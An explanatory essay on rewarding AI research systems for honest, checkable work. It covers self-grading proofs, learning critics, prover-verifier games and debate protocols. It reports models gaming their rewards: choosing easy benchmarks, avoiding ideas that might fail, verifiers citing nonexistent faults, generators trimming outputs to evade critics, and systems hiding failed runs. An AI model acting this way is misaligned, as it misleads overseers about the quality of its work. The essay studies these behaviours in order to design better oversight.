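The experiment is suggestive but not conclusive, because the team did not train a comparison model with a different score for failed runs. Models often lose variety in reinforcement learning, even on mathematics problems where every answer can be graded. The team also used a single prompt for each task, which may have encouraged repetition. They tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalizing similar ideas, but stopped those runs when neither change brought clear gains in the first few rounds.

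The team had more success when it used the scores to guide a search without retraining the model. In each round, some new ideas built on earlier successes, while others had to be completely different from earlier ones. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result from students in a graduate course. The search used stronger models than the training experiment did, so the comparison is imperfect, but reserving some attempts for unfamiliar ideas may be one way to limit the narrowing.

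Another is to make ambitious ideas easier to test. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a project with the same results and reports that one author's preferred next step was to improve the coding agent so that it could handle more complex ideas. In the invented example, if the ambitious idea ran 80% of the time, it would earn 0.48, more than the simple one.

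AI systems can also favor easy tests without being trained to. Luo and colleagues asked The AI Scientist to choose four benchmarks from a set of 20 that ranged from very easy to very hard. When the list showed the best previous score on each benchmark, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when the scores were hidden. Agent Laboratory did not favor easy benchmarks and mostly picked the first four on the list. Having the developer choose the benchmarks is therefore safer.

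### Keeping integrity checks apart from judgments of worth

Hullman considers current AI well suited to *integrity filtering*, which checks whether a paper is what it claims to be, for example whether its citations exist, its materials are available and its code produces the reported numbers. *Epistemic filtering* uses signals such as robustness or preregistration to decide which research is more valuable. Hullman objects to treating these signals as measures of worth without explaining why they should be.

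Ma similarly distinguishes a claim's validity from its novelty and importance. A reviewer who knows the field can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty and importance from the abstract, but checking its validity requires tracing the argument through the evidence and methods. Better records mainly help reviewers check validity.

Under this division, the developer can lower the reward when data and logs are missing, without claiming that open research is better research. It could make complete records a condition for receiving any reward, then have people judge the importance of the question separately. This is safer than adding a testability score to an importance score, because a sum would let a system make up for a trivial question by answering it in a very testable way.

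The separation is incomplete if the system chooses its own questions, because it will still avoid those on which it might fail the integrity check, as Qwen3-30B seems to have avoided ideas that might not run. The severity score is similarly biased toward claims in fields where critics are good at finding errors. A developer can reduce both effects by choosing the questions, deciding in advance how much computing each one gets, and comparing papers only with others on the same question, so that work on hard questions isn't judged against work on easy ones. Somebody still has to decide which questions are worth the computing.

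Hullman would also have developers write down what each signal is supposed to indicate, which decision it affects, when it could mislead and how authors might adapt to it. Missing logs, for example, would indicate that the system may have run experiments it didn't report, and developers would withhold the reward until the logs arrived. This signal could mislead when an outside laboratory's equipment keeps no logs. A system would probably adapt by running many more experiments than it needed, so that the failed ones were hard to find among thousands of pages of records.

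## Can authors and critics be rewarded for exposing errors?

Logs and data help a critic search for errors, but the author often knows where the work is weakest. A no-flag reward gives the author no reason to disclose those weaknesses, because an author who admits an error loses as much reward as one who is caught. A developer could instead reward whoever exposes an error, whether that is the author or a critic.

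### When admitting an error pays

Suppose an author finds an error in a finished paper. If the author hides it, critics catch it with probability d and the author then loses L, so hiding costs d × L on average. If admitting the error costs A, the author does better by admitting it only when

A < d × L

Suppose L is 1 and A is 0.3. For the open paper in the earlier example, d is 60%, so hiding the error loses the author 0.6 on average, which is more than the 0.3 lost by admitting it. The author therefore does better to admit the error. For the closed paper, d is 10%, so hiding the error loses the author 0.1 on average, and the author does better to keep quiet.

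The developer could reduce the penalty for admitting an error to below 0.1, but a paper with an admitted error would then earn nearly as much as a correct one. Authors can either admit a known error or stay silent, so the error never lowers their expected reward by more than d × L. A low detection rate therefore weakens the incentive to be right as well as the incentive to admit being wrong.

Raising L while keeping A the same encourages authors to admit errors. With L at 10, authors who hid an error in the closed paper would lose 1 on average. But authors who never noticed their errors would face the same penalty, and so would authors whose correct work was wrongly flagged.

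### Grading one's own proof

The AI company DeepSeek has used a reward of this kind for mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their proof-writing model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate checking model, the verifier, easily found flaws. They therefore trained the writer to follow each proof with a review and a grade: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The verifier graded the proof on the same scale. If the output had the right format, the writer earned

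reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's grade, s′ is the writer's own grade, and m is a second checker's score for the quality of the writer's review.

If the verifier finds a fatal flaw in a proof, the writer earns a reward of up to 0.24 for admitting the flaw and nothing for claiming the proof is correct. A writer that submits a correct proof and reviews it accurately earns 1, so it does best by fixing the flaw before submitting.

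The incentive changes when the verifier can miss the flaw. The table assumes that m is 1 and that the verifier gives a flawed proof 0 if it catches the flaw and 1 if it doesn't.

| What the writer does | Flaw caught | Flaw missed | Average if d = 60% | Average if d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the flaw | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Claims the proof is correct | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Under these assumptions, admitting the flaw earns the writer a higher reward only if d is above 50%. The reward depends on how the writer's grade compares with the verifier's, so a writer facing a weak verifier earns more by predicting what the verifier will miss than by being honest.

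Shao and colleagues added the second checker because the verifier could exploit its reward too. They had first rewarded the verifier for matching the grades that human experts gave to proofs, so it could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low grade while citing faults that didn't exist. The team had experts rate the verifier's reviews, then used the ratings to train the second checker to assess whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade. Including this checker's score in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the reviews from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second checker itself, without making the verifier's grades less accurate.

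As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. The team responded by running many reviews of each new proof and labeling it correct if none of them found a genuine fault. Under this no-flag rule, an error that every review missed would train the verifier to accept a flawed proof. The team reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgments, and in the last two rounds of training the automated labels replaced human ones entirely.

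With a large amount of computing power, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier. When the model failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the reward for honest self-grading contributed.

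### A critic that keeps learning

A developer can also train the critic to find errors while training the author to avoid them. In *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2025), for example, a *generator* writes a biography, a *critic* names a statement in it that is probably false, and a *validator* checks that statement against Wikipedia. If the statement is false, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

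The generator is rewarded whenever the critic fails to name a real error, which is close to rewarding it for drawing no flags. But the critic improves along with the generator, and the validator rejects false flags.

This method raised the precision of Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The gains were smaller on programming tasks, where the critic proposed test cases that might make a program fail. For one model, the average score across several benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6. A method that ran about 40 times as many test cases reached 55.9.

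The researchers then removed parts of the system. The table shows the results for biographies by a smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic learns, validator gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Critic stays fixed | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic learns | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

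The generator trained against the fixed critic wrote fewer correct facts than it had before training, although its precision was slightly higher than that of the generator trained against the learning critic. It had partly learned to avoid the critic by saying less. Eventually, about 81% of the statements that the fixed critic challenged were true, compared with about 60% for the learning critic.

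Similarly, with the programs, the share of the fixed critic's test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. Wu and colleagues found that the generator had simplified or shortened its programs in ways that avoided detection without fixing the bugs.

This is some of the most direct evidence that rewarding a model for getting past a critic can make its output less informative. The effect was modest, a loss of about two correct facts out of 20 in short biographies written by a small model. Having the critic learn as well prevented the loss, but only when the validator was reliable. When the validator's verdicts were random, training did slightly more harm than good.

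Checking a research claim is rarely as easy as searching Wikipedia. Confirming one objection to an experiment may require rerunning it. The method would still save effort, because the critic picks the claim most worth checking.

### Training a model to be easy to check

A critic's job is easier if the author writes for the critic. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems. When they trained a model only for correct answers, its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

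The team then set up a game between a small model, the verifier, and a much larger one, the prover. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays a helpful role and with incorrect ones when it plays a sneaky role. After each round, the team retrains the verifier on solutions from both roles, using the known answers.

Over several rounds, the flaws in the sneaky solutions became subtler, and the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful solutions became more accurate, and people found them as easy to judge as the solutions the model wrote before training. The game worked best when the verifier was much smaller than the prover, but not too small. A verifier the same size as the prover did not become more robust and left the solutions hard to read, while one with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable.

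Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is almost a no-flag reward. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, then retrained the verifier on those solutions. The prover generally took longer to exploit each new verifier. But in a small pilot study with design flaws, people did not become better at judging the solutions.

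Even the full game made the model less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. To avoid this loss, Kim and Lee used one model to solve the problem and another, the *translator*, to rewrite the solution so that a verifier could check it. The translator had to keep the solver's answer.

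With smaller models than OpenAI's, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model trained on a version of the original game was right only 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee note that this model had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

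Separating the two jobs could let a research system explore freely and explain its findings afterward. But the translator writes a new argument for the answer, which may differ from how the solver reached it. A valid argument is enough in mathematics, but a reader of an experiment also needs to know how many analyses the system tried, and a clear explanation could leave that out. Both versions of the game also need known answers for training, which open research questions don't have.

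### Debate and tangled arguments

In AI debate, one model defends a claim, another attacks it, and a human judges the outcome. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole argument, because the debaters narrow down their disagreement. If one model has written a large program, for example, its opponent might object to a single function. After a few exchanges, the dispute might come down to which version of a software library is installed, which the judge can look up.

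This fails if the author can break the claim into parts so that nobody can tell which part is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. A fast test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors, and finding them can be practically impossible. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know from the test that at least one range does contain a factor, but neither knows which.

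Suppose there are ten ranges and only one contains a factor. The critic can only guess which range to challenge, and the dishonest author can then split that range into ten more. After three rounds, the critic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having picked the range with the factor every time, even though the author has disclosed the whole argument and the critic is certain that it is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the critic estimates probabilities and doesn't have to find the flaw. The author, called the *prover*, breaks the claim into parts, and the critic, called the *estimator*, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The prover earns more the further off the estimate was, but loses reward for naming the wrong direction. The debate continues on the chosen part, and in the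 last round a human judges the estimate directly.

In the prime number example, the estimator can assign each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't find a badly wrong estimate and earns very little. An honest prover with a correct claim does better because, if the estimator gives a true part a low probability, the prover can pursue that part until the estimator or the human corrects the estimate. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so this final gain outweighs any earlier losses.

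Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works under two main assumptions. The honest prover must know the correct answer to every part of its argument. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only limited doubt about the conclusion. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. The majority would disappear only if at least a quarter of those studies were wrong. Each percentage point of doubt about the individual studies therefore adds at most four points of doubt about the conclusion. In a proof with 100 essential steps, one point of doubt about each step could add up to 100 points.

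Without stability, the protocol still stops a dishonest prover from benefiting, but it may reject an honest one. It therefore works better for conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence than for long chains of deduction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and debate the rest.

The result is theoretical and holds on average over many debates, so the judge can still be wrong in any one of them. The estimator may also need a lot of computation, since the bound in the proof includes a factor of 2 to the power of three times the number of parts. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, though a trained model might need far less computation. Debate can also expose private or dangerous data, since *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even honest debaters can reveal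 unwanted information in the transcript.

An early version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are now among the paper's authors.

### Paying people to find errors

Critics of published research rarely get much credit. The ERROR program at the University of Bern, which began in February 2024, pays them. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* describes how it works. The organizers choose highly cited papers, mostly in psychology, and ask the authors for permission to review them. A reviewer then checks the code, statistics and citations for a fee of up to 1,000 Swiss francs. Reviewers also receive a bonus for finding errors, with more for serious ones, up to 2,500 francs. Authors receive 250 francs for answering questions and providing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor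 errors or none.

The program planned to review 100 papers in four years. By August 2024, it had selected 134 papers, but only 17 (13%) had authors who agreed to take part. Most of the other authors did not reply. Some data no longer existed, and some authors said they could not legally share theirs.

By then, the program had published one review, of a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel. The reviewer found only minor errors. Wessel then ran a simulation and estimated a 96% chance that the dataset contained at least one error the review had missed. Few authors would volunteer that estimate if their pay depended on having no flags.

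One review is weak evidence of how common errors are, and the authors who agree to a review are probably more confident in their work than those who don't. The extra 250 francs for a clean result is also a small reward for having no errors flagged. It gives authors who doubt their work one more reason not to reply, though their reputation probably matters much more to them.

The reviewer's basic fee matters because bonuses alone would draw critics to papers that are easy to check. Suppose a critic earns 2,500 francs for showing that a paper's main claim is wrong, and nothing otherwise. The critic would earn 300 francs on average from examining the open paper in the earlier example, because there is a 12% chance that it is wrong and the critic can show it. The closed paper would earn the critic only 100 francs on average, because that chance is 4%. Critics would then examine open papers and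 ignore closed ones, which would make openness even riskier for authors. The developer can avoid this by assigning papers to critics or by paying more for errors in work that is hard to check.

AI is making it much cheaper to find errors in research. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well language models find errors in studies of government policies. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. In July 2026, a model found 99% of the errors in the part of the test with one error per paper. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

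Critics that cost little can examine work that few people would otherwise check, so an obscure topic is less likely to keep errors hidden. In 2007, the physicist Garrett Lisi offered $100 to anyone who could find sign errors in his online notes. An AI agent claimed the money in September 2026, according to FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker*.

But somebody still has to confirm what the critics report. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long paid $2.56 to the first reader who finds each error in some of his books. In November 2026, he temporarily stopped examining new reports because readers with language models were sending them faster than he could check them. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #7* (2026) reports that most of the recent submissions he sampled repeated errors other readers had already found. A developer who rewards AI critics would need to filter out duplicates and confirm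 the remaining reports automatically, much as the validator did for the biographies.

### Errors that left no record

These methods work best when critics can see the evidence. A proof is complete on the page, Wikipedia covers the subjects of the biographies, and the mathematics problems have known answers. But experimental research often depends on files that only the author has. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential paper on government debt that accidentally left five of 20 countries out of a key calculation. A graduate student found the error three years later in a spreadsheet that the two economists had shared.

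If they had deleted the spreadsheet, a larger bounty would not have recovered it. Nor can a bounty recover the missing results when an AI system runs an experiment 20 times, reports the best run and keeps no record of the others. A critic may suspect this, but a human judging a debate about it would have no records to inspect. An honest author who ran the experiment only once could not prove that either.

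Rewarding admissions does not solve this problem. When nobody can detect the missing runs, d is zero, so the system has no incentive to admit to them if admission carries any penalty. If the developer removes the penalty, the system has no incentive to stop discarding runs. Automatic logs that the system cannot edit raise d above zero, which allows the developer to attach some penalty to an admission.
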